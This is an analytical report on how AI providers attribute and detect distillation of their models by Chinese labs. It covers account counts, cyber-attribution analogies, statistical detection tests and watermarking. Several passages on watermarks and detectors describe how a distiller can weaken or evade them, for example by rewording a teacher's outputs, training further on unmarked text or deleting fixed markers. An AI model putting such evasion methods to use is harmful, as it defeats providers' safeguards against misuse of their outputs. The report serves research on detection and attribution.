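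Resellers make it harder to count a lab's exchanges even after a provider has identified the lab. In February Anthropic described one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. It later found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic may be right that Alibaba used a group of accounts and still attribute someone else's exchanges to Alibaba. It has not published an error rate for its counts.

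### Converting exchanges into training data

The February counts add up to 16.55 million exchanges. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would make the total roughly 165 to 415 billion tokens, close to his estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax alone. He writes in Interconnects that Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning examples came to 20 billion tokens, and that a set ten times larger would be very reasonable. The February total is 8 to 21 times the size of the Olmo 3 set.

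DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges amount to less than a fifth of the Olmo 3 set, which helps explain why Lambert called their likely effect negligible. The same conversion gives 121 to 303 billion tokens for the 12.1 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in July. Lambert's judgement was reasonable for the model DeepSeek was preparing in February, but it no longer holds for anything DeepSeek trained after the summer. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, far more than the tenfold increase Lambert had in mind.

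At the other extreme, if every attempt had succeeded, OpenAI's 16,000 requests would amount to 160 to 400 million tokens, at most 2% of the Olmo 3 set. That is a small collection, even though reasoning traces may be more useful per token than ordinary answers.

All of these figures depend on the assumed length of an exchange, which may be much too high for agents. At every step, an agent typically resends the whole session to the model. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens and a session lasts 20 steps. The exchanges grow from 1,000 tokens to 20,000 and average 10,500, which is within Lambert's range. Together they total 210,000 tokens, but the session contains only 20,000 tokens of distinct text, so the conversion overstates the training data about tenfold. Much of the suspected distillation involved coding and tool use, where such sessions are common.

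Labs also discard poor answers, and many exchanges never produce a new example. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in one ten-day period and says Zhipu used most of them to clean text it had already collected. Counting each cleaning pass as a new example overstates the size of the collection. Cutting the totals tenfold to allow for this would still leave Alibaba with at least 150 billion tokens, but would reduce DeepSeek's July total to between 12 and 30 billion, about the size of the Olmo 3 set.

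### What the counts miss and what they include by mistake

Each provider sees only its own customers. Anthropic says that Zhipu collected solutions to cybersecurity problems from another American company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them. Anthropic's count would include the grading but not the solutions, which were probably more valuable. Its count for SenseTime also leaves out the transcripts that SenseTime bought, because Anthropic would have recorded those conversations under the original users' accounts. A low count is therefore poor evidence that a lab distilled little.

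The counts can also be too high, because distillation resembles other heavy use of a model. A lab that wants to compare Claude with its own model might run Claude on 500 coding problems, five times each, with 50 steps per attempt. That would produce 125,000 repetitive exchanges aimed at one narrow skill, close to DeepSeek's entire February count. Evaluation alone probably doesn't explain DeepSeek's count, since Anthropic reports prompts asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which a test of coding skill would not need. It is not a plausible explanation for Alibaba's count, which would have required about 1,200 evaluations of that size in three months.

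Ordinary product use is harder to separate from distillation. When Moonshot or DeepSeek relayed a customer's request to Claude, the exchange served the customer whether or not the lab later trained on it. Anthropic counts these labs' exchanges as distillation without saying how many were relayed or what share the labs saved. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models. This helped its research but was distillation only if Alibaba trained a model on the results, and Anthropic does not say whether the 151 million includes such work.

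Account records rarely show what a lab did with the text, but they can when its engineers use the provider's model for the training work itself. Anthropic says SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and launch and monitor training runs. Such records are much better evidence that a lab trained on the text than a count of exchanges is. Anthropic also says Alibaba trained three generations of Qwen, versions 3.5 to 3.7, on reasoning text taken from Claude. Anthropic does not explain how it knows this, but it may have been able to observe the process because Alibaba used Claude in its own research and development.

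Anthropic says its own research found that distillation produced significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these labs had collected. It does not report how large the gains were, which student models it used or how many exchanges they needed.

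## Lessons from attributing cyberattacks

Anthropic and OpenAI identify the lab behind a group of accounts much as security firms identify who broke into a computer network. They all start from traces such as network addresses and the timing of activity, and they usually keep some of their evidence secret. Security firms and intelligence agencies have decades of practice at attributing attacks, and have made some well-documented mistakes.

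### From a trace to a culprit

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. At the technical level, investigators use log files, malicious code and the servers that controlled it to establish how the intruders got in. At the operational level, analysts combine these traces with information such as the political setting and the skills the attack required, and test competing explanations. At the strategic level, senior officials judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next, because log files can show how an intruder got in but rarely the motive.

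In 2014, the security firm CrowdStrike linked a hacker who called himself "cpyy" to a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. A CrowdStrike researcher used registration data to connect the name to a man called Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album had a folder labelled "office", with pictures of military hats and a building in Shanghai. The researcher matched the building to the unit's headquarters. Rid and Buchanan find the case convincing because several sources supported the same conclusion, but they report that leading security firms disagree about how strong such personal links are as evidence.

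### Likelihood and confidence

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also called ICD 203, requires American intelligence analysts to distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that a claim is true: "likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. According to National Intelligence University, Congress began requiring agencies to express uncertainty properly after the September 11 attacks and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, which contained unexplained statements of confidence.

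Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen about 5,000 heads can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence, while someone who has never seen the coin might also say 50%, but with low confidence. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its February attributions, which told readers that it trusted its evidence, but it gave no probability that DeepSeek, for instance, had run the accounts. The directive does not bind private companies, but an intelligence analyst making the same accusation would also have to address the likelihood and discuss plausible alternatives, such as a reseller acting for several customers.

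A claim also becomes less likely to be true as it moves up the levels, from the engineer to the lab to its leaders. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a particular engineer ran a group of accounts, an 85% chance that the engineer was working for the lab if so, and a 70% chance that the lab's leaders ordered it if both are true. The chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.70, or about 57%.

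### APT1 and shared infrastructure

In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant accused Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army of running a long espionage campaign against 141 victims. Mandiant's *APT1* called the hackers APT1, short for "advanced persistent threat", and linked them to the unit using only unclassified information. The unit resembled the group in its mission, capabilities and resources, and was in the area the hacking appeared to come from.

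Mandiant sold security services and stood to gain from the publicity, but it published a lot of evidence that outsiders could check. *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter, 2013) announced the release of 3,000 indicators. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China?*, these included domain names, network addresses and digital fingerprints of malicious files, so other companies could search their own networks for signs of the same hackers. The indicators could not confirm that the hackers were soldiers, but that claim had some independent support. The Project 2049 Institute, a research group in Virginia, had already identified Unit 61398 as a cyberespionage unit in 2011.

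The US government charged five officers of the unit in May 2014. According to Rid and Buchanan, the indictment contained fewer forensic details than Mandiant's report, though it described the victims and the timing of the thefts. Rid and Buchanan favour publishing such details because outsiders can use them to improve the analysis and defend their own networks. But publishing also warns the hackers. The activity that Mandiant exposed stopped for 41 days, then stayed below normal for almost four months. Anthropic has a similar reason to withhold the metadata it says identifies DeepSeek's researchers.

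Hackers often reuse servers to save money, and APT1's careless reuse helped investigators connect its intrusions. Shared servers or tools are weaker evidence when several groups use the same server or get their tools from the same supplier. Rid and Buchanan cite the security firm FireEye, which found "digital quartermasters" that supplied the same software to several hacking groups. Resellers of Claude accounts create the same difficulty for Anthropic, which found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in accounts that Alibaba also used. A payment method or network address shared across those accounts may identify only the reseller. To identify the lab, Anthropic needs a clue in the requests or their metadata.

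### Olympic Destroyer and false resemblance

In February 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Parts of it resembled tools used by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, and some analysts saw similarities to the code of Chinese groups. Researchers at the Russian security firm Kaspersky then examined a hidden block of data that Microsoft's programming tools insert into a file to record which versions of the tools built it. The block exactly matched one in an older Lazarus program, but the tools it listed were too old to have built the rest of Olympic Destroyer. The attackers had copied the block to mislead investigators. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and several others.

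The exact match looked like the strongest evidence in the file, but it pointed to the wrong country. Kaspersky exposed the forgery by comparing the block with code that would have been much harder to fake. Working hours and language settings are also easy to fake, as Rid and Buchanan had warned four years earlier. Shared code is better evidence when few people have access to it. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Duqu and Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, because the two programs shared important code that was not widely available.

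Claude's answers, by contrast, circulate so widely online and through other models that a new model can come to resemble Claude without any forgery. A distiller could also forge evidence by opening accounts in a rival lab's name, but that seems a less likely source of mistakes than shared accounts and inherited text, because a distiller mainly wants to avoid attention.

### Applying the levels to distillation

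A provider investigating distillation first has to connect an account to a person. It has an advantage over most investigators of break-ins because it handled every request and can often read what the customer asked. Anthropic claims to have made this connection by tracing requests to individual DeepSeek researchers, and since it has the metadata, it could well be right.

Connecting the person to the lab takes more evidence, because an employee might be comparing models, working on a private project or running a small experiment that few colleagues know about. Long-running activity, company payments and requests that match an unreleased product would strengthen the link, but they wouldn't show that the lab trained on the answers.

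Attributing the exchanges to the lab's leaders takes a further step. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba. That many would have needed a substantial budget, so some managers probably knew about them. But those managers may have had different aims for different requests, such as serving customers, testing Qwen or collecting training data.

Accusers sometimes also hold the Chinese government responsible. Rid and Buchanan warn against inferring state direction without enough evidence. In their hypothetical case, Saudi investigators trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume that Iran directed them. According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through industry but do not tell companies to distil American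 models.

### Independent investigators

*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND Corporation review of major cyberattacks, found that investigators had no standard method and no common measure of confidence. The public often doubted government accusations because officials had political reasons for making them and kept their sources secret. The report proposed a permanent organisation of companies and independent experts that would investigate major attacks and publish its evidence. The organisation would have no government members and no power to punish anyone. According to the Internet Governance Project (2017), the researchers wanted it to include members from rival countries so that no one side's politics would taint the findings.

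Microsoft, which paid for the study, had already called for an attribution body made up of governments, according to CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution*, so RAND's researchers at least departed from their sponsor's proposal. They conceded that an organisation without access to government intelligence would fail to solve some cases. Rid and Buchanan think only states have the resources to attribute the most sophisticated attacks with much certainty.

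Government intelligence may matter less for distillation than for cyberattacks, because the providers hold the account records and the accused labs hold the training records. A panel could examine Anthropic's metadata in confidence and report whether it identifies DeepSeek's staff. The panel would have to be independent of both companies and governments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already exchange some information about distillation through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but all three compete with the accused labs.

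A bill that a House committee approved in April 2026 would make the US government responsible for attribution instead. The executive branch would have 180 days to identify the entities responsible for distilling American models, and would have to publish a list of them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports sanctions, argues that such a process could show how much each lab relies on distillation. It acknowledges that the public record does not yet show this and that the debate has rested on disclosures by the targeted companies. An official assessment would draw on more sources, but it would come from a government that has already accused China.

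### Who did it and how much it helped

Investigators of a cyberattack have largely finished once they know who was responsible and why. In a dispute about a follower lab's progress, the main question is how much another lab's model outputs improved the follower's model. This is closer to damage assessment, and even a perfect attribution would not answer it.

Rid and Buchanan classify the damage from an attack as direct or indirect and as immediate or delayed. The Shamoon malware disabled 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, which was direct and immediate damage that the company could count. When stolen designs later help a competitor, the damage is indirect and delayed, the hardest kind to measure. Rid and Buchanan's example is Nortel, a Canadian maker of network equipment that suffered a long-running breach before it collapsed. How much the breach contributed to the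 collapse is still disputed.

Distillation is harder still, because the provider's loss can differ greatly from the follower's gain. A lab might pay full price for every answer and save months of work, or use thousands of fraudulent accounts and get data that makes its model worse. Even Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* concedes that outsiders struggle to measure how much distillation improves a follower's model.

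The US government can act against a company without measuring how much distillation contributed to its models. To put the company on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it is involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy interests. A listing would therefore be poor evidence that distillation contributed much.

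### What governments have said

On 23 April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memo saying that the government had information indicating industrial-scale distillation by foreign entities based mainly in China. Defense One (2026) reports that the memo named no companies. In a post on X quoted by MeriTalk, Kratsios used the stronger phrase "has evidence", but press accounts of the memo and the post do not describe any. According to The Signal's *US warns of ‘industrial-scale’ efforts by China to extract AI technology* (2026), he conceded in the memo that distilled models do not fully match the originals, but argued that they let foreign companies offer comparable products much more cheaply.

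The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three labs Anthropic had accused in February. The department may have had its own intelligence, but the public has not seen any. If it was relying on Anthropic's disclosure, its warning added no independent support for the accusations.

American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu in July, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions the same month. In September US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of targeted, industrial-scale distillation, but The Straits Times mentions no technical evidence for the charge. It also quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work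 disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, and neither side offered an estimate that outsiders could check.

China's government has called the accusations baseless and the threats of sanctions "technological bullying", according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Chinese officials were more conciliatory in Chengdu, according to a US official. They defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, though they made no specific commitments. As reported, China's denials come with no more evidence than the American accusations.

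Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) sets out the Chinese case at greater length. It argues that American companies want government protection for their enormous investments, and that they apply a double standard because American firms also distil Chinese models. Its example is Composer 2, which the American coding company Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Cursor started from weights that Moonshot openly published, which is different from training on another model's answers. The American companies' commercial motive is a good reason to check their accusations, but it does not show that the accusations are false.

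Some of the clearest public evidence comes from Chinese researchers' own papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one paper, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described having two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, write non-Chinese examples, which the team refined, scored and used to train smaller Qwen models. Because the researchers described this themselves, no one has to trace an account to establish that they collected those outputs and trained on them. The paper doesn't cover Alibaba's largest models, though, and a distilled model with Qwen in its name is not necessarily Alibaba's work. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a version of Qwen.

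## Testing a model for traces of a teacher

Anyone who can question a follower's model can look for traces of a teacher in its answers, without account records or the lab's cooperation. Many Chinese labs also publish their models' weights, which lets outsiders calculate the probability a model assigns to any text. Account records mainly show that a lab collected a frontier model's outputs, while tests of the follower's model provide evidence about whether the lab trained on them.

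### Names and phrasing

Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, as Hindustan Times notes. A student model could learn this from Claude's answers, but also from conversations with Claude that people have posted online. A lab can delete every mention of a rival's name before training, so a model that names itself correctly may still have had a teacher. And if Moonshot and DeepSeek passed customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, a reply that names Claude as its source may have come from Claude itself. A tester can rule that out by running the published weights on a separate machine.

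A teacher's phrasing is harder to remove than its name, so testers also count the short word sequences that two models' answers share. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. The team, which included an OpenAI employee, trained 24 small students on the outputs of known teachers and kept the 19 that improved. It then tried to pick each student's teacher from four candidates, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

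Choosing the candidate that shared the most word sequences with the student identified the teacher every time when it was Meta's Llama 3.3, a third of the time when it was Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and never when it was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Perhaps the students wrote like Llama whoever had taught them, since Llama's answers contain no long reasoning trace. If so, the test favours Llama, and its perfect score when Llama was the teacher doesn't show that it can reliably identify teachers.

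### How probable the model finds a text

Membership inference checks whether a model gives a text unusually high probability, as it might if the text was in its training data. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −log *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives each token. A low loss means the model finds the text probable, but some texts have a low loss under any model. When Rawat and colleagues chose the candidate teacher whose answers had the lowest loss, they identified Llama in 29% of the cases where it was the teacher and never identified the other two teachers.

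Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, asked a narrower question: did a lab use a particular question when it distilled? They assumed that the tester has the question but not the teacher's answer. Measuring how probable the model found the question itself worked no better than guessing, so they looked at what the model wrote in reply. Distilled models chose their words with near certainty on questions they had trained on, and hesitated more on new ones. The score is

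$$S=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max(0,\tau-p_i)^{\alpha}$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*th token the model writes when it always picks the most probable one. The researchers used the first *M* = 300 tokens, with τ = 1 and α = 0.6. *E* is the number of those tokens with probability below τ. A token with probability 0.99 adds 0.06 to the sum and one with probability 0.6 adds 0.58, so a low score suggests that the model has seen the question.

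The researchers measured success by the AUC, the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen seen question above a randomly chosen new one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Their best result was 0.918, for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on a dataset called S1. On two other datasets the AUC was between 0.56 and 0.73, depending on the model's size.

A provider could run this test on questions that suspicious accounts sent. A positive result would connect those exchanges to a training run, but it might not identify the teacher, because a lab could have trained on the same questions with answers from its own model.

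### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Rawat and colleagues got much better results by measuring change. Their method needs an earlier version of the suspect model, preferably from before the suspected distillation. The tester sends the same prompts to each candidate teacher and calculates the loss of every answer under both versions of the suspect. A candidate's score is the average fall in loss:

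$$\text{score}=\text{loss}_{\text{earlier}}-\text{loss}_{\text{suspect}}$$

Suppose candidate A's answers have a loss of 0.95 under the earlier version and 0.80 under the suspect, while candidate B's answers have losses of 0.62 and 0.60. The reference-based method picks A, because the loss fell by 0.15 on A's answers and by only 0.02 on B's. Plain membership inference would pick B, because B's text is easier to predict and so has the lower loss under the suspect.

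This method identified the right teacher for all 19 students. It also picked DeepSeek's R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven released models that were openly trained on R1's outputs. It worked without the original prompts, but unusual instructions to the teacher could cause errors. When the researchers had Llama write in a special format, accuracy fell to 50%. Showing the candidates examples of the student's own writing raised it to 75%.

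Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher was harder. The tester checks whether the gap between the two best scores exceeds a threshold set on models with known histories. Two sets of prompts must also give the same answer. When the threshold came from other students of the same teachers, the gap check was correct in 83% of cases. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, the full test never wrongly identified another candidate as the teacher. When the threshold came only from students of other teachers, accuracy fell to 61% and the test identified the wrong teacher for 5 of the 19 students.

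The method requires the teacher's reasoning traces. When the researchers gave it only R1's final answers, it failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven released models. Outsiders therefore can't reliably use it to detect distillation from Claude, because Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning. But Anthropic has the traces, so it could train its own student models to set the threshold, then test any follower that publishes two generations of weights.

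Rawat and colleagues also tried the method on models with disputed or unknown histories. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, R1 ranked clearly first among the candidate teachers. That fits the dates, since R1 came out between QwQ's preview and final versions. For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top.

Another clue pointed to o1 as the teacher, because o1 uses unusual typographic characters far more often than most models. Both R1 and models trained on o1's outputs assigned noticeably higher probability to o1's text when those characters were intact than when plain codes replaced them. The gap was more than ten times as large for R1 as for the o1-trained models, but it may be inflated because R1 was compared with a much smaller and older DeepSeek model.

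The method gave a puzzling result for GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model. The top candidate teachers were R1 and the QwQ preview, perhaps because all three models learned from o1, whose hidden reasoning the method could not use. OpenAI had also published no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, a far older model. They call all these cases a preliminary exploration.

### Shadow models

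A tester can also train two groups of "shadow models", one for each possible history, and see which group the suspect resembles. In *Poster*, a short conference paper, Chen and Du (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the starting point for the suspects and the shadows. They trained 50 shadows on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers, using a random half of the same 500 questions for each shadow.

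They then calculated how probable each model found the teacher's reasoning on each question. For every question, the two groups of shadows gave two bell curves, one for distilled models and one for independent models. The suspect's value on that question is more likely under one curve than the other, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods is its evidence score. Adding the scores over all 500 questions gives a total, Λ. The *p*-value comes from ranking the suspect's total among those of the independent shadows:

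$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of independent shadows with }\Lambda\text{ at least as high}}{51}$$

If no independent shadow scores as high as the suspect, *p* is 1/51, or just under 0.02. At a significance level of 0.02, the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent ones. This accuracy came from adding up results across questions, since single questions gave an AUC of only 0.64 to 0.67.

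The test had advantages that a real investigation might lack. Chen and Du assumed that the tester knows some of the questions the suspect trained on and trains the shadows with the same procedure as the suspect. Their independent shadows learned from reference answers, not from another model's reasoning, so a suspect taught by a different reasoning model might look distilled from the suspected teacher.

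### Kimi K3 and the hidden reasoning of closed models

In August 2026, a team of researchers looked for signs that recent open models had learned from closed models' reasoning. The Indian Express lists their affiliations as the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk. Their paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), compares six open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 90 problems, 78 in programming and 12 in mathematics.

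The researchers gave each open model the first four words of a closed model's reasoning on a problem and let it continue. They removed those four words, then trained a classifier to distinguish the continuation from the closed model's reasoning by style. Giving Moonshot's Kimi K3 the four words lowered the classifier's AUC from 0.97 to 0.93 against Sol and from 0.99 to 0.97 against Opus. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 also became harder to distinguish from Opus, with the AUC falling from 0.99 to 0.94. Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no comparable change.

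With an AUC of 0.93, the classifier could still usually tell K3's outputs from the hidden reasoning, although The Indian Express called them "strikingly similar". K3's reasoning also became shorter after four opening words from Opus, falling from a median of 5,700 tokens to 2,500, compared with 1,100 for Opus itself. Those words contain no instruction about length, so K3 must have associated them with shorter reasoning. But four opening words from Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, also shortened K3's reasoning, to 3,500 tokens, and moved its style about as far towards Opus. Unless K2.5's openings themselves resemble Claude's, part of the effect is unrelated to Claude.

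A separate experiment on 30 exam questions had a better control. The researchers gave K3 the first 1% of Opus's reasoning and compared its final answers with Opus's. On science and mathematics questions, a measure of shared wording rose from 0.16 to 0.31. The same measure barely changed for Inkling. When K3 instead received the start of Inkling's reasoning, its answers did not become significantly more like Inkling's, so K3 was not just imitating whatever it was given.

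The study found no evidence that K3 had memorised the reasoning. K3 would need about 10 billion attempts to reproduce a 16-token stretch of Opus's reasoning on the exam questions. DeepSeek-V3.1's result is weak evidence about DeepSeek's recent conduct, because the model came out in 2025, before either closed model. But the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash assigned much lower probability to the closed models' text than K3 did.

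The researchers write that their analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". They used a small number of problems and copies of the reasoning that may contain errors, and they didn't control the services that ran the open models. The results make it somewhat more likely that K3 trained on text from Claude or OpenAI's models, but they can't show how Moonshot obtained any such text.

### Marks that a provider plants

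A provider can make its outputs easier to trace by marking them in advance. One kind of statistical watermark uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens to divide the vocabulary in half at each position, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In *n* tokens of unmarked text, about *n*/2 will be favoured by chance, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. If *G* tokens are favoured, the excess in standard deviations is

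$$z=\frac{G-n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

Suppose a student inherits a slight preference and picks favoured tokens 52% of the time. Over 1,000 tokens, *z* is about 1.3, which could easily be chance. Over 100,000 tokens, it is about 12.6, which is too high to be chance if the tokens are roughly independent. Repeated phrases aren't independent, so detectors count each repeated combination only once.

Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that students do inherit such preferences, an effect they called radioactivity. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta describe Sander's detector as the only earlier one that could work from a suspect's text alone in this setting, and they present a more sensitive one. The new detector calculates how training on the suspect's answers would change the weights of a small third model, then does the same for the teacher's text under the real key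 and under 999 decoy keys. After removing the changes that unmarked models' text would also cause, it checks which key's changes best match the suspect's. If the real key comes first out of 1,000, the *p*-value is 0.001.

Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 student models at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. When the watermark depended on one preceding token, their method detected 79% of students and the older method 29%. With three preceding tokens, the figures were 45% and 1.3%.

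Mixing other text into the training data weakens the signal. With three preceding tokens, the new method did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training examples carried the watermark, and its detection rate exceeded 90% only when at least 75% of them did. Detection also depends on asking about the subject the student was distilled on. Students distilled on mathematics were almost undetectable from their answers to coding questions.

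Further training can also hide the watermark. When Chang and colleagues trained distilled students further on unmarked reasoning text, the detection rate fell to 3% at a 5% false-alarm rate, while the students' score on a mathematics test rose by 4.8 points. This counts against their suggestion that evading the test means giving up the capability the distiller wanted, which they based on the finding that most of the students the test missed had failed to learn the task. Reinforcement learning, unlike training on unmarked text, left the watermark detectable.

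A follower could weaken a watermark by having its own model reword the teacher's answers before training on them, because the watermark's signal lies in which token follows which. According to Rawat and colleagues, Pan and colleagues found in 2025 that distillers can often weaken or remove watermarks. Rewording also weakens tests that need no watermark. Chen and Du still detected suspect models trained on paraphrased reasoning, but those models' scores moved closer to the scores of the independent models.

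Other marks use a recognisable pattern instead of a preference for certain tokens. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a pattern planted only in answers to mathematics problems. When those problems made up 5% of a student's 1,000 training examples, the student used the pattern in 57 of 100 answers to similar problems, above the detection threshold of 22, and never in answers to general questions. *RedAct* (2026) covers marks in the logs of agents using tools, and warns that a distiller can weaken them by deleting fixed markers, rewording rare phrases or training the student further.

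Any test for a planted mark needs controls. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student picked up its teacher's watermark, but the test also flagged students of the unmarked teacher at slightly above its 1% target for false positives. The researchers therefore recommend using students of an unmarked teacher to set the threshold. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) also proposes a planted fingerprint, with *p*-values meant to limit false accusations.

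Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026, according to Chang and colleagues. The watermark can't reveal training on the exchanges from May to July that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba and Moonshot, or settle how Moonshot trained K3. It could help with later models, although a lab might also pick up watermarked text that people posted online.

### Access and scale

| Test | Access to the suspect | What else the tester needs | Largest student in controlled tests |
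|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Token probabilities | Questions the lab may have used | 32 billion parameters |
| Rawat and colleagues | Token probabilities | An earlier version of the model and the teacher's reasoning | 4 billion |
| Chen and Du | Token probabilities, or its top choice at each position | Questions from its training data and 100 shadow models | 3 billion |
| Chang and colleagues | Text only | A watermark planted before the distillation | 8.2 billion |

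R1 has 671 billion parameters, more than 80 times as many as the largest student in the watermark experiments. Rawat and colleagues also trained their students on little data, usually about 1,000 examples, and Chang and colleagues used 1,900. The examples generally came from one teacher, and the training generally took place just before the test. A follower lab may mix billions of tokens from several teachers with its own data, then run months of reinforcement learning. Shadow models would be the hardest test to scale up, because the tester would have to train many models comparable to the suspect.

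### How much a positive result should change one's mind

A positive test means little without an estimate of how often the test flags models that did not distil. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab trained on Claude's outputs, and the test detects 90% of models that did. Bayes' rule gives the chance after a positive result:

$$P(\text{distilled}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times f}$$

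where *f* is the false-alarm rate. Among 100 such labs, 30 would have distilled and the test would flag 27 of them. If *f* is 10%, it would also flag 7 of the other 70, and 27 of the 34 positives, or 79%, would be correct. If *f* is 40%, it would flag 28 innocent labs and only 49% of the positives would be correct.

The false-alarm rate is usually the least certain input. Rawat and colleagues saw no false alarms in 19 trials when they set their threshold using students of the same teachers, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 15%. With unfamiliar teachers, they had 5 false alarms in 19 trials and detected 13 of the 19 true teachers. At those rates, a positive result would raise a 30% chance of distillation to only 53%. The false-alarm rate for real follower models could be higher still, because independently trained models learn from much of the same public text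 as Claude.

The watermark test has the opposite weakness. With a 45% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, a positive result would raise the 30% chance to over 99%, but a negative result would lower it only to 19%. A negative result therefore doesn't show that the follower trained its model without a teacher.

Several positive results don't necessarily add up to a strong case, because they may share a cause. For example, a model may both call itself Claude and write like Claude because it was trained on the same Claude conversations posted online. Treating the two results as independent would then count the same evidence twice.

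### Traces without gains and gains without traces

Even if we were certain that a lab had trained on a teacher's outputs, we would not know how much it gained from them. Rawat and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter student repeatedly during training and could identify its teacher after 32 examples, for each of the three teachers they used. Chen and Du trained their suspect models to be about as capable as their starting model, and still detected every distilled one. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, one type of student solved only about 4% of school mathematics problems after distillation. Their test still flagged 84% of these students at a 1% false-alarm rate when the watermark depended on one preceding token.

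A student model can also improve substantially and show only a faint trace of its teacher. In Rawat and colleagues' controlled experiments, the six students of GPT-OSS improved by 4 to 14 percentage points on a mathematics test, and the method detected all six. The seven students of Llama improved by 1 to 12 points, and the method detected only one. Llama doesn't write out long reasoning, which probably made its influence harder to detect. The strength of a trace may therefore depend more on how distinctive the teacher's writing is than on how much the student learned.

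## Why independent models also resemble each other

Two labs that never use each other's models can still build models that write alike and make the same mistakes. The more alike these models are, the more often a test for traces of a teacher model will flag a lab that didn't copy one. The resemblance has at least four sources: labs train on the same public data, that data contains AI-generated text, labs use similar training methods, and some labs learn from open models that may have learned from closed ones.

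### The same public data

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that has scanned the public web regularly since 2008 and publishes each scan. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that filtered versions of this archive go into the most widely used language models. The average scan since 2019 holds about 1.6 billion pages with a usable amount of text. Labs also draw on the same public code, textbooks and openly published sets of instructions with model answers. Two models that learn to predict the same forum post will both pick up its phrasing and any mistakes in it.

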